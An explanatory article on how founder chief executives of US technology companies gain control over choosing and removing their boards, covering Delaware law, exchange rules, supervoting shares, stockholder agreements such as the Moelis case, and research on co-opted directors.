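# Founder-led technology companies and the chief executive's power to choose and remove the board

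## Who normally chooses a company's board, and who can dismiss it?

A board of directors is legally responsible for directing a company, and one of its main jobs is appointing and dismissing the chief executive. In a US listed company (one whose shares trade on a stock exchange), shareholders normally elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive to run the business. If the business goes badly, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and if they fail to act, the shareholders can replace the directors.

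Founder-led technology companies often depart from this arrangement. A founder who stays on as chief executive may also hold most of the shareholder votes, commonly through dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) lists Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, among the companies with such shares, and reports that Elon Musk would keep a majority of SpaceX's ten-vote shares after the company sells stock to the public.

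The usual rules for choosing and dismissing a board come mostly from the state where a company is incorporated and the exchange that lists its shares. Delaware is the most common state, but Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, and the law firm Cooley, in *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), counted ten proposals to leave Delaware for Texas in the first half of 2026.

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Section 142 leaves the choice of officers, including the chief executive, to the company's bylaws or to the board.

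A few directors can be enough to dismiss a chief executive. More than half of the boards in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies, have eight to ten members, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum under Delaware's default rule, and three of those five can carry a vote. The chief executive often sits on the board too. ISS-Corporate's *Proxy Season 2026* found that nearly 40 percent of S&P 500 companies have an independent chair, so at most of them the chair is an executive or has some other tie to the company.

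### One director's path onto the board

A company's nominating committee, a group of its directors, normally proposes candidates for the board. The New York Stock Exchange requires every member of this committee to be an independent director, one who meets the exchange's tests for having no material tie to the company. The committee either selects the candidates for the next annual meeting or recommends them to the full board, which can refuse them. Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, also lets a company's independent directors vote on candidates without a committee, as the law firm Weil explains in *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026). On both exchanges, if a contract gives an investor the right to name a director, that nomination need not go through the committee.

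The company then sends shareholders a proxy statement, which sets out the meeting's business and lets them vote without attending. A federal disclosure rule, *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, requires the company to identify which candidates are independent. A shareholder who dislikes the board's candidates can propose others and campaign for them. In *Universal Proxy* (2021), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, adopted rules that let shareholders in these contests pick from both sides' candidates on one card. The rules require the challenger to solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power (*SEC's Universal Proxy Rules Benefit Shareholders*).

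A board cannot stay in office simply by never calling an election. Under section 211 of the Delaware Code, *Meetings of stockholders*, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order a meeting if 13 months have passed since the last one, or sooner if the company has missed a date it had already set.

Under Delaware's default rule, plurality voting, the candidates with the most votes fill the open seats. When nine people stand for nine seats, all nine win even if each gets only one vote. Shareholders can withhold their votes, which embarrasses a candidate but has no legal effect. Under majority voting, the main alternative, a candidate in an uncontested election needs more votes for than against. Rourke, Wenger and Wendt (2026), of the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, found in *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board Without Majority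 Support* that 1,882 of the US companies the firm covered, or 48.8 percent, used plurality voting. Only 22 of them were in the S&P 500. Shareholders can change the standard through a bylaw, and Delaware law bars the board from repealing it.

A sitting director of a Delaware company who fails to win a majority can stay in office, because section 141(b) keeps directors in place until a successor takes the seat or they resign or are removed. Rourke and colleagues therefore go too far in describing majority voting as the only standard that forces an unpopular director to stand down. Companies get around this by collecting irrevocable resignations in advance, conditional on a failed vote. Many resignation policies still let the board decide whether to accept, and boards often refuse. Rourke and colleagues report that 72 of 22,635 US candidates failed to win majority support in the 2025 season.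 Seven resigned, boards rejected the resignations of six more, and the rest kept their seats. In the 2026 season, 63 candidates fell short of a majority, four left, and boards rejected 11 resignations (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026, *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*).

A director can also join the board without a shareholder vote. When a seat falls vacant between meetings, or the company enlarges its board, section 223 of the Delaware Code allows a majority of the remaining directors, or a sole remaining director, to fill it unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Shareholders vote on the new director only at the next election for that seat. But if the directors in office make up less than half of the full board, holders of at least 10 percent of the voting stock can ask the court to order an election.

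### Removing a director before the term ends

Under Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can remove one director or the entire board, with or without cause. "Without cause" means that they need not allege misconduct. The majority is of all the votes that exist, not just those cast, so a shareholder who doesn't vote in effect helps the director stay. If some shares carry extra votes, the majority is counted in votes rather than shares.

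Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces this rule through *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have reduced the size of the board. A board that has fallen out with a member can leave that person off the next list of candidates or ask for a resignation. A chief executive acting in that role cannot remove a director either.

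Delaware's courts have also stopped companies from making it harder to remove directors than the statute allows. In 2015, the court invalidated provisions at the energy company Vaalco that permitted removal only for cause. A company can impose that limit only if it has a staggered board or cumulative voting, which lets shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate (Richards, Layton & Finger, *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, 2016). In the 2017 case *Frechter v. Zier*, the court threw out a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required more than a simple majority for removal (National Law Review, 2017).

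Getting to a vote may be the harder part. Only the board, or people authorised by the charter or bylaws, can call a special meeting of shareholders. But unless the charter forbids it, section 228 of the Delaware Code lets holders with enough votes to pass a measure at a meeting sign a written consent instead, without advance notice. Thousands of scattered shareholders would find that difficult to organise, but one person with most of the votes can sign alone.

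A staggered board, also known as a classified board, takes shareholders longer to replace. Delaware lets a company divide its directors into as many as three classes whose terms end in different years. With nine directors in three equal classes, shareholders fill three seats a year, so a challenger who wins every contest still needs two annual meetings to gain a majority. Removing directors does little to speed this up, because shareholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Investors tend to dislike the arrangement. Cooley counted 31 management proposals in 2026 to abolish staggered boards, with average support of 79 percent. About a third failed anyway, largely because changing the charter or bylaws can require a supermajority of all outstanding shares.

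If the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, only holders of that class vote on removing those directors without cause. A court can remove a director only if the director has been convicted of a felony connected with their duties, or if an earlier judgment found that they breached the duty of loyalty. The court must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is needed to prevent irreparable harm to the company.

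### What the stock exchanges require

State law generally does not require independent directors, but the NYSE and Nasdaq require listed companies to have a majority of them on the board and to put them in charge of the company's accounts, executive pay and director nominations. The NYSE requires a committee made up entirely of independent directors for each of these areas. A newly public company has a year to comply in full.

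The board decides whether a director is independent, but under NYSE rules a director cannot qualify if the company has employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any 12 months of that period, apart from directors' fees and certain deferred pay. Other tests cover close relatives, the company's auditors and large business dealings. The exchange says its concern is independence from management, and it does not treat even a large shareholding as disqualifying by itself. None of the tests depends on who picked the director. A founder can therefore recruit a full slate of acquaintances who all count as independent, provided the board finds no material relationship between them and the company.

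A listed company is "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than 50 percent of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, an independent nominating committee or an independent pay committee. It still needs an independent audit committee, and, as Weil notes, its outside directors must still meet without management present. It must disclose which exemptions it uses. If the controlling holder's votes fall to 50 percent or below, the exemptions end and the company has a year to meet the requirements it was exempt from.

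The exemption removes the committee that would normally keep a dominant shareholder from drawing up the list of candidates. One defence is that a shareholder with most of the votes will decide the election no matter who draws up the list. That defence is weaker when the shareholder is also the chief executive, because the nominating committee exists partly to keep management from choosing its own supervisors.

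### How the chain works in practice

Shareholders seldom use the powers described above. By Cooley's count, candidates for Russell 3000 boards received 95.4 percent support on average in 2026, and those at technology companies received 94.3 percent. Most ran unopposed. Saffari's *2026 Proxy Season Review* covers 98 campaigns by activist investors (shareholders who buy a stake and press for changes) that concluded in 2026. Six of the campaigns reached a vote. The activists gained 58 board seats, 57 of them through settlements.

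Elections still have an effect despite these numbers. Companies gave up those 57 seats to people who could otherwise have taken the dispute to a ballot. Saffari also found that 49 chief executives left within a year after an activist targeted their company, although some would presumably have gone anyway. The vote works mainly as a threat, and only when a challenger has some chance of winning.

Chief executives can influence the choice of directors even without special voting rights. They cannot sit on an independent nominating committee, but they can suggest candidates to it. According to FindLaw, SEC rules require a company to disclose what kind of person recommended each new candidate, and "chief executive officer" is one of the categories. Strand (2020), in *Total Control*, argues that dominant technology chief executives have much more power because they control directors' nomination,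 pay and retention, and that the directors they pick have little reason to press shareholders' interests against them.

At an ordinary company, outside shareholders can limit this influence by voting the board out. They cannot do so when a founder holds most of the votes. The directors may be able and conscientious, and they still owe fiduciary duties (the legal duties of care and loyalty) to the company and its shareholders, but the founder can replace them for supervising the founder's work.

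### Choosing, removing and blocking

Three powers are involved here, and a chief executive can have one without the others.

Whoever holds a majority of the votes can choose the directors at each annual election, and a contract can give someone the right to name directors to particular seats. Influence over the nominating committee can have much the same effect, as long as nobody challenges its nominees.

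A shareholder with most of the votes can usually also remove directors before their terms end, but not always. At a company with a staggered board and no contrary charter term, a founder with 60 percent of the votes could choose three of nine directors each year but couldn't remove the other six without cause. At a company with annual elections and written consent, the same founder could remove and replace all nine in an afternoon.

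The power to remove directors can also protect a chief executive from dismissal. If the board dismisses a founder who controls the shareholder vote, the founder can install a new board, which can reverse the decision. A chief executive with few or no shareholder votes might also have this protection. Delaware allows a company's charter or bylaws to require more than a simple majority for board decisions. If a nine-member board needs eight votes to dismiss its chief executive, the chief executive and one ally on the board could prevent it. A charter can also give one director extra votes, so a chief executive with ten votes could outvote eight other directors with one vote each. Even directors with full legal authority to dismiss a chief executive may hold back if they believe that investors, customers or much of the staff would leave too.

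## How does a founder keep the power to choose and remove directors?

A founder usually secures this power before the company goes public, when the founder and a few early investors write the charter and outsiders decide only whether to buy shares on those terms. Adding these terms later is harder. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) explains that since 1994 the US exchanges have let companies list with several classes of shares, but a listed company may not reduce its existing shareholders' voting rights.

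### Supervoting shares

The best-known device is the supervoting share, which typically carries ten votes where an ordinary share carries one. Both usually have the same claim on profits. Suppose a founder holds a fraction x of all the shares, every one of them supervoting, and everyone else holds ordinary shares. The founder's votes are then proportional to 10x and everyone else's to 1 − x, so the founder's fraction of the total vote is

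10x / (10x + 1 − x) = 10x / (1 + 9x).

Suppose a founder holds a fraction x of a company's shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder has a majority when 10x is greater than 1 − x, which happens once x passes 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. If each of the founder's shares has k votes, the threshold is 1/(k + 1). In *Contractual Control in Dual-Class Corporations*, Shobe and Shobe (2025) mention Airbnb, which listed with 20-vote shares, and Groupon, which listed with 150-vote shares. The threshold is about 4.8 percent for Airbnb and 0.7 percent for Groupon.

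Founders tend to sell shares over time, and they can lose their voting majority by doing so, because supervoting shares generally turn into ordinary shares when sold. If a company has 1,000 shares, and the founder holds 100 with ten votes each while the rest carry one vote each, the founder has 1,000 of 1,900 votes, or 52.6 percent. Selling 20 shares would leave the founder with 800 votes and raise everyone else's to 920, cutting the founder's portion to 46.5 percent. The founder can sell at most nine shares without losing the majority.

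Conversion on transfer reduces the voting power a founder loses by selling shares. If the 20 shares had kept their ten votes each in the buyers' hands, the founder would have dropped to 42.1 percent. Conversion can even increase a founder's power when someone else sells. Suppose two founders each hold 100 supervoting shares out of 1,000 shares in total. Each has 1,000 of 2,800 votes, or 35.7 percent. If one sells everything, those shares convert to one vote each, and the other founder then has 52.6 percent of the votes without buying any shares. A founder's percentage also rises when early investors sell supervoting shares.

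A company can also dilute its founder by issuing new shares, for instance to pay staff or buy another business. If the company in the example issues 200 ordinary shares, the founder falls from 52.6 to 47.6 percent of the votes. If it issues 200 non-voting shares instead, the founder's economic stake drops from 10 to 8.3 percent but the founder's share of the votes doesn't change. Non-voting shares can also let a founder raise cash without losing votes. The company could give every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they already own, and the founder could then sell the 100 new shares, halving the economic stake to 5 percent. In 2017, Snap sold the public only non-voting shares, so the buyers could not vote on directors.

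Some charters contain a sunset clause, which ends unequal voting after a set time or event. In a 2019 study reviewed by Adams and Ferreira, Kim and Michaely found such clauses at two-thirds of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015. But most of the clauses took effect only when the controlling shareholder transferred shares or let their stake fall below a certain level, so the controlling shareholder could largely decide when unequal voting ended.

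Supervoting shares count only when shareholders vote. Directors still appoint officers, fill vacancies and assign committee seats, so a founder who wants a say in those decisions, or who expects to lose the voting majority one day, needs another means of control.

### Reserved seats and pooled votes

A founder can also keep control by holding a class of shares that elects most of the board. If the founder holds all of a class that fills five of nine seats, the other shareholders can't replace that majority, even if they can outvote the founder on everything else. The founder alone can also remove those five directors without cause. The class can be as small as one share, which lawyers call a golden share. A company can also give this right to someone other than a founder, as Anthropic does by letting a body of trustees elect most of its directors.

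Founders can also rely on other shareholders' votes. In a voting agreement, shareholders promise each other to vote for certain candidates. A proxy authorises someone to vote another person's shares. In a voting trust, which section 218 of the Delaware Code permits, shareholders transfer their stock to a trustee who votes all of it. A founder may need only a few extra votes. The founder who sold down to 80 shares has 800 of 1,720 votes, and proxies over another 61 ordinary shares would restore the majority. The founder then depends on the goodwill of those shareholders, at least once they are free to withdraw their proxies.

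Shareholders who pool their votes can decide who becomes a director, but not how that director then votes. In the 1956 case *Abercrombie v. Davies*, six shareholders who could together name eight directors had agreed that all eight would vote as a block. If seven agreed on a decision, the eighth had to vote with them, and if seven could not agree, an arbitrator would decide. The shareholders also promised to remove any director who did not comply. The Court of Chancery refused to enforce the agreement because it prevented the directors from fulfilling their duty to use their own judgment.

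### Protecting the founder's own post

A founder with a friendly board may still worry about being dismissed as chief executive. A charter can limit the board's powers, so it could require the holders of supervoting shares to approve any dismissal of the chief executive. The directors could not remove this requirement on their own, because changing the charter normally requires a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval, and the founder could vote the change down.

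Other charter terms protect the post less directly. When DreamWorks Animation listed in 2004, its charter reserved the nominating committee for two of the founders, Jeffrey Katzenberg and David Geffen, or people they chose, and for the director elected by a special class of shares, if that class existed. Katzenberg was the chief executive, so at an ordinary company the independence rules would have kept him off that committee.

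### Rights by contract

A founder can obtain many of the same powers through a contract with the company, often called a stockholder agreement. These contracts are easy to overlook because most debate about founder control concerns share classes. Shobe and Shobe read the listing documents of 284 US companies that went public with supervoting shares between 2000 and 2021. They excluded companies worth less than $100 million at listing and those that had two share classes only for tax or regulatory reasons. Of the 284 companies, 73, just over a quarter, also gave insiders significant rights by contract or through charter or bylaw terms that named them. These insiders include private equity funds and parent companies as well as founders, so the figure for founders alone must be lower.

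The most common right was to name candidates for the board. Airbnb agreed to put its three founders on the board's own list of candidates for up to 20 years, or until they had sold 90 percent of their shares. Rent the Runway, a clothing rental company, had 11 directors when it listed in 2021. Jennifer Hyman, its co-founder and chief executive, could name nine of them as long as she held 15 percent of the votes. Two investment firms could name one each, so the nominating committee had no seat to fill on its own judgment.

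Shobe and Shobe give two reasons why a founder who already controls the election would also want a contractual right to nominate directors. First, a controlling shareholder can reject a candidate, but without a nomination right, the nominating committee may keep proposing people who are acceptable rather than the founder's first choice. Second, the contractual right can last longer than the founder's voting control. At the mortgage lender loanDepot, the insiders' shares, which carried five votes each, were to become ordinary shares five years after listing, but the founder could keep naming two directors as long as he held 5 percent of the votes.

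Some contracts also let an insider veto decisions the board would otherwise make. Warner Music's controlling shareholders could block the hiring of a chief executive, finance chief or general counsel. Unlike a director, who must act in the company's interest and can be outvoted, the holder of a veto can block the whole board.

### The Moelis case

Moelis & Company is an investment bank rather than a technology company, but a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, became the test case for these rights. Moelis, who was chief executive and chairman, signed a stockholder agreement with the company in April 2014, the day before its shares began trading. After the listing he controlled 96.8 percent of the votes. The agreement required the board to get his written approval for 18 kinds of decision, including the annual budget, any dividend, borrowing more than $20 million and the removal of a senior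 officer. Since he was a senior officer, the board could not dismiss him without his consent. He could also name a majority of the directors for as long as he kept about 4.46 million shares and met a few other conditions.

Moelis then sold most of his stake. Shobe and Shobe count 33.3 million shares in 2016, 11.2 million in 2020 and 4.9 million in 2021, when his voting power fell to 44.8 percent. In 2024 he still had 4.5 million, just enough to keep the right to name most of the board. Laster (2024), the Delaware judge who heard *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, records that Moelis waived his right to a majority of the seats in 2021, 2022 and 2023 so that the company could meet the stock exchange's rules for companies without a controlling shareholder. Moelis kept the 18 approval rights. Shobe and Shobe therefore somewhat overstate his power when they conclude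 that the agreement left him in firm control of the board.

The pension fund, which owned shares in the bank, sued in 2023. It relied on section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, which says the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and a stockholder agreement is neither. The company replied that every contract limits a board to some extent, and that nobody considers a loan agreement illegal because it restricts dividends. It argued that if this contract was invalid, any contract could be challenged.

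Laster answered with a two-step test. A court should first ask whether a contract is an ordinary commercial deal or an arrangement for dividing power inside the company. Only the second kind raises a problem under section 141(a), and the court then asks, following *Abercrombie*, whether it takes away the directors' own judgment in a very substantial way. The 18 approval rights together plainly did. Moelis could still name candidates, and the company could agree to put them on the ballot, but the agreement could not oblige the board to recommend them. Shobe and Shobe counted how many dual-class companies had given insiders rights like those Laster considered.

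| Right given to an insider | Companies with it, out of 284 | Laster's ruling on Moelis's version |
|---|---|---|
| Naming candidates for the board | 60 | Valid on its face |
| Replacing a nominee who leaves mid-term | 18 | Invalid |
| Limiting the size of the board | 14 | Invalid |
| Choosing committee members or the chair | 19 | Invalid for committees |
| Vetoing board decisions | 16 | Invalid as a package |

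The ruling would have left most founders' nomination rights intact, and a determined founder could still have obtained the rest. As Laster acknowledged, Moelis could have put nearly all of these terms in the charter before the listing. Even in 2024, the board could have issued him a golden share carrying many of the same rights. The objection that the ruling depended only on which document contained the terms therefore has some merit. But a charter is a public document that binds everyone who buys the shares, and after a listing shareholders normally vote on changes to it, while a board can sign a contract without their approval.

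Delaware's legislature overrode the ruling within months. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18), which took effect on August 1, 2024. It lets a company agree with a current or future shareholder not to take certain actions, to seek that person's approval first, or to ensure that the company or its directors act in a particular way. The board decides what the company should receive in return. The section also covers older contracts, except where a lawsuit was already pending or complete by the effective date.

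A contract under section 122(18) cannot do anything that a charter could not lawfully do, and a company can use its charter to give up the power to make such contracts. The same act keeps section 141(a) in force for contracts that delegate authority to an officer. A founder must therefore bargain as a shareholder rather than as chief executive. This is not much of an obstacle, since the section sets no minimum shareholding. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls the change a watershed and sees few limits on the rights a company can now grant. Shareholders can still sue over how someone uses those rights. A valid agreement does not protect directors from a claim that they breached their fiduciary duties in following it, as the law firm Jenner & Block points out in *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*.

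The Moelis lawsuit continued because it predated the new section. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had waited nine years to sue. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026), the delay would not have mattered if the contract had been void, meaning without legal effect from the start. But the court held that the contract was at most voidable, meaning that it stood unless someone challenged it in time, because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. The court did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a).

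That question now matters mainly for the remaining older lawsuits. One concerned Goosehead, an insurance company whose shares each carry one vote. Its founders, Mark and Robyn Jones, and a few other early owners no longer hold a majority, but a 2018 agreement lets them name candidates for most of the board and choose its chair while they own at least 10 percent of the shares. The agreement also required their approval to hire or dismiss the chief executive. In 2022 Goosehead made the founders' 30-year-old son its finance chief, and the shares fell by more than 21 percent in a day. A shareholder sued, and in June 2026 the court approved a settlement in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (Laster, 2026). The early owners kept the right to name candidates for most of the seats but gave up their veto over hiring and dismissing senior officers. The board may now override their remaining vetoes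 if its fiduciary duties require it.

### Why investors accept these terms

Dual-class shares, which carry unequal voting rights, used to be unusual among companies going public. In Adams and Ferreira's data on 3,290 US listings, the proportion with dual-class shares rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025, with most of the increase after 2010. Until about 2015, technology companies were no more likely than others to list with dual-class shares. Since 2020, most have, including nearly all of the largest. In 2025, dual-class companies made up close to 95 percent of the market value of that year's technology listings.

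Not all dual-class companies have a powerful founder. Field and Lowry (2022), reviewed by Adams and Ferreira, found that the chief executive controlled less than a tenth of the votes in nearly 60 percent of dual-class listings from 1988 to 2017. Often a parent company held the supervoting shares. But founder-controlled companies account for almost all of the growth in dual-class listings. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), also discussed by Adams and Ferreira, found that they rose from 3 percent of all listings in 1994–2006 to 19 percent in 2017–2019.

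Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to bargaining power. A founder who can raise plenty of money privately has less need to go public and can insist on better terms when they do. In their data, founders kept more control when private investors had more unspent money and when more late-stage venture capital was available. They found no such pattern in companies with other kinds of controlling shareholder. Software and web companies also became markedly more likely to list under a founder's control after cloud computing arrived in 2006 and reduced the capital they needed.

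Venture capitalists have the large stakes and negotiating experience to resist dual-class shares, and for a while such listings were rarer among the companies they backed. In technology, that difference has disappeared. From 2013 to 2025, 38.8 percent of venture-backed technology companies listed with dual-class shares, compared with 36.4 percent of other technology companies. Venture capitalists may have lost bargaining power as they competed to fund the most promising founders. This would fit the finding that, among venture-backed companies, founders tended to have less control after more rounds of fundraising. But Adams and Ferreira think it equally possible that venture capitalists never objected to unequal votes in principle and accept them where they suit the company.

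Investors who buy at the listing have less bargaining power. A small shareholder's vote almost never decides anything, so an investor loses little by giving it up, while refusing means going without the shares. An analyst at the research firm IPOX told Reuters that some investors might accept weaker votes at SpaceX in order to own part of a company with few equals. Other investors accept the argument that a founder with an unusual plan needs protection from shareholders who want quick results.

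Bargaining power explains how founders get control, but not why they ask investors for it instead of a higher share price. Adams and Ferreira point out that founders might choose control because they know things about the business that outsiders can't see, or because they enjoy benefits that other shareholders don't. They add that the evidence on bargaining fits both explanations.

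## Why might a board chosen by the chief executive govern less well?

A chief executive's influence over the choice of directors can affect who joins a board, what directors are willing to say there, how much they know and how long they stay. Each effect would leave different evidence.

### Choosing sympathetic directors

A chief executive can end up with a friendly board without picking cronies. A founder who plans to lose money for ten years on an unproven product will naturally recommend people who think that is a good idea. If this kind of selection is happening, directors chosen by the chief executive should differ from other directors from the day they arrive, for instance in how well they already know the chief executive. They should also be lenient even when nobody could punish them for being strict.

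Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied US companies between 1994 and 1996, before the stock exchanges required independent nominating committees. They counted a chief executive as involved in choosing directors if he or she sat on the nominating committee, or if the company had none. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who did not work for the company but had conflicts of interest. When these companies did appoint an independent director, the share price reacted less favourably than at other companies. In a working-paper version, Shivdasani and Yermack add that these independent directors were more likely to sit on many other boards, which would leave them less time for each.

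Chief executives have since lost this formal role at most companies. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) applied the same definition to the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies. The proportion with an involved chief executive fell from about 54 percent in 1998 to 1.9 percent in 2010.

Informal influence has lasted longer. The SEC requires companies to disclose who recommended each new candidate, which gives a partial view of this influence. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) examined 20,746 appointments of independent directors at US listed companies from 2010 to 2019. Companies had disclosed the source of the recommendation for only 5,590 (26.9 percent), and the SEC had done little to enforce the rule. Where the source was disclosed, search firms had recommended 42 percent of the directors, existing independent directors 29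 percent, and the chief executive or another executive about 20 percent. The true figure for executives is probably higher, because companies that disclosed only some of their sources were less likely to disclose the source for directors who already knew the chief executive.

Executives might recommend people because they know talented candidates whom the other directors could not reach, or because they want loyalty. Ferri and colleagues found little sign of special talent. About a fifth of the directors recommended by executives had run a listed company, similar to the share among those recommended by independent directors, compared with a third of search firms' candidates. Nearly half of the executives' picks had never served on a board before, and share prices did not react more positively to their appointment.

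There were stronger signs that these directors were loyal to the chief executive. Executives recommended directors more often where the chief executive was powerful, for example by also chairing the board. Among recommended directors with a direct connection to the board, 84 percent of those recommended by executives were connected to the chief executive, compared with 49 percent of those recommended by independent directors. Shareholders later cast more votes against the executives' candidates, which Ferri and colleagues interpret as a response to management-friendly decisions.

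Women made up 24 percent of the directors whom executives recommended, 30 percent of those recommended by independent directors and 38 percent of those recommended by search firms. Ferri and colleagues suggest that chief executives may recommend fewer women to avoid stricter supervision, which earlier research had linked to female directors. But in the small number of companies with a female chief executive, women made up 40 percent of the directors whom executives recommended, so many chief executives may simply recommend people from their own circle. The study covers only candidates who became directors, and it cannot establish that the source of a recommendation caused a director's later behaviour.

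A chief executive who helps to pick directors cannot count on their support. Ferri and colleagues recount that in 2011 Hewlett-Packard let its new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, join a special committee to find directors. The committee selected four people with professional ties to him, but the board dismissed him that September.

### Gratitude and fear

A director who arrives with an open mind may still be lenient with the chief executive who arranged the appointment. A board seat brings money, status and contacts, and most people feel they owe something to whoever gave them these. Friendship can have a similar effect. In a doctoral dissertation at Emory University, Kim found that chief executives with social ties to their directors earned more, and that their pay depended less on performance. If gratitude explains such findings, a director should be stricter with a later chief executive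 than with the one who recruited them. The leniency should also continue after the recruiting chief executive loses the power to remove the director.

Directors who fear losing their seats will probably become bolder once the chief executive no longer has power over those seats, either in their last term or when someone else gains control over reappointment.

Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that formal independence is a weak protection at a company with a controlling shareholder, because directors are grateful to the controller and fear being removed. The controller's vote decides whether a director stays, whatever the other investors think, so even a formally independent director has good reasons to please the controller and few to protect anyone else.

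Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that professional pride and legal duties also influence directors, but they are mainly concerned with decisions where the controller's interests conflict with those of the other shareholders. In 2012, for example, Google adopted a plan to issue non-voting shares, which protected its founders' control. A committee of independent directors negotiated and approved the terms, but the founders had the votes to replace its members. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, compared a controlling shareholder buying out the other investors to an 800-pound gorilla who wants the last of the bananas, and the independent directors to little chimpanzees.

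Formal independence still seems to have some value. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite studies of reforms in Korea, Taiwan, India and China suggesting that adding independent directors can raise the share value of controlled companies.

Controllers seldom need to threaten directors openly. The controlling shareholder of the fruit company Dole did threaten a director who opposed a transaction the shareholder had proposed, according to a 2015 Delaware judgment that Bebchuk and Hamdani discuss. But a controller can usually leave a troublesome director off the next list of candidates and give some other reason. This makes directors' fear hard to measure. If the consequences of objecting are obvious, a director may never object, and the controller may never have to respond.

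In *Beyond Beholden*, Lin (2019) challenges the standard account that directors defer to controllers because they want to repay past favours and fear retaliation. Directors may also care about positions they do not yet have. In *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, Levit and Malenko (2014) model directors who hope for invitations to other boards. In their model, a reputation for siding with shareholders can help or hurt a director's prospects, depending on how well other companies are governed, so strong governance systems become stronger and weak ones weaker. Founder control is now common among technology companies, so a director of one may have reason to expect the next invitation to come from another founder.

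### Depending on the chief executive for information

Outside directors work part-time and get much of their information about the company from management. The chief executive has great influence over which problems the board hears about, when it hears about them and which solutions it is offered. Even a director who wants to challenge a proposal will struggle to do so without the facts. A chief executive who also chooses the directors can favour people who lack the expertise or contacts to find things out for themselves. Such a board would probably learn late about problems employees already knew about, and ask harder questions after hiring its own advisers or talking to staff directly.

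But the need for information is also a good argument for friendly boards. Directors advise and supervise the chief executive, and they can't give useful advice about problems they haven't heard of. A chief executive who expects directors to treat bad news as grounds for dismissal has a reason to hide it, and may be more candid with people they trust. A stricter board could therefore know less and supervise less well.

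Some evidence from Australia supports this argument. The Australian stock exchange asked listed companies to appoint a majority of directors with no links to management or to large shareholders, or explain why they hadn't. Swan and Forsberg (2014) found that companies performed worse as formally independent directors replaced outside directors with such links. The directors with links had made better decisions about acquisitions and put more incentives into the chief executive's pay. However, a director with ties to a large shareholder has a strong reason to watch management closely. The Australian findings are therefore stronger evidence for directors who know the company and have something at stake than for friends of the chief executive.

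### Silence and resignation

A director who disagrees with the chief executive can object, keep quiet or leave. If most of the board sides with the chief executive, a director who objects can expect to lose the vote and perhaps the next nomination, so resigning may seem more sensible than continuing to object. The remaining directors can usually fill the vacancy themselves, so the board can become steadily more uniform without the chief executive removing anyone.

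Unanimous votes would be poor evidence of agreement on a board chosen by the chief executive. Dissent might be being suppressed or removed if critical directors left before their terms ended, if their replacements had closer ties to the chief executive, or if objections came out only after directors had resigned. Coles and colleagues found that the longer a chief executive had been in office, the fewer independent directors remained from before the appointment, even though independent directors still made up about 69 percent of the board. This is consistent with dissenters leaving, but ordinary retirements would have the same effect, so the figures cannot show which explanation is right.

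### How a successful chief executive gains influence

In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) try to explain why boards often supervise chief executives effectively even though chief executives help choose them. In their model, the directors and the chief executive bargain over who will fill vacancies, though this bargaining may be only an understanding about which candidates would cause trouble. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able the directors think he or she is compared with possible successors, and they revise that estimate as results come in.

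A chief executive with good results is hard to replace, and can use this to press for directors who are less inclined to supervise. The existing directors may agree because they would rather accept a friendlier colleague than lose the chief executive. After poor results, they have less reason to compromise and can insist on a more independent director.

Close supervision also becomes less valuable as the directors grow more confident in the chief executive. Suppose the chief executive is either good, and worth $10 million more to the company than a replacement, or bad, and worth $10 million less. If the directors think there is a probability p that the chief executive is good, keeping them without further checks is worth, in millions of dollars,

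10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If the directors could find out for certain, they would keep only a good chief executive, which is worth 10p on average. As long as p is at least one half, so that they would otherwise keep the chief executive, an investigation is therefore worth

10p − (20p − 10) = 10(1 − p).

The investigation is worth $4 million when p is 60 percent, but only $1 million when p is 90 percent. If it costs $2 million, the directors should investigate only the first chief executive.

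Weaker supervision can be a reasonable response to success, at least when the directors agree to it. But if the chief executive's judgement later gets worse, the friendly directors are still there and may be slow to notice or act. In the model, poor results eventually weaken the chief executive's bargaining position. A founder with most of the votes, however, does not depend on the directors' good opinion and can keep choosing them after results turn bad.

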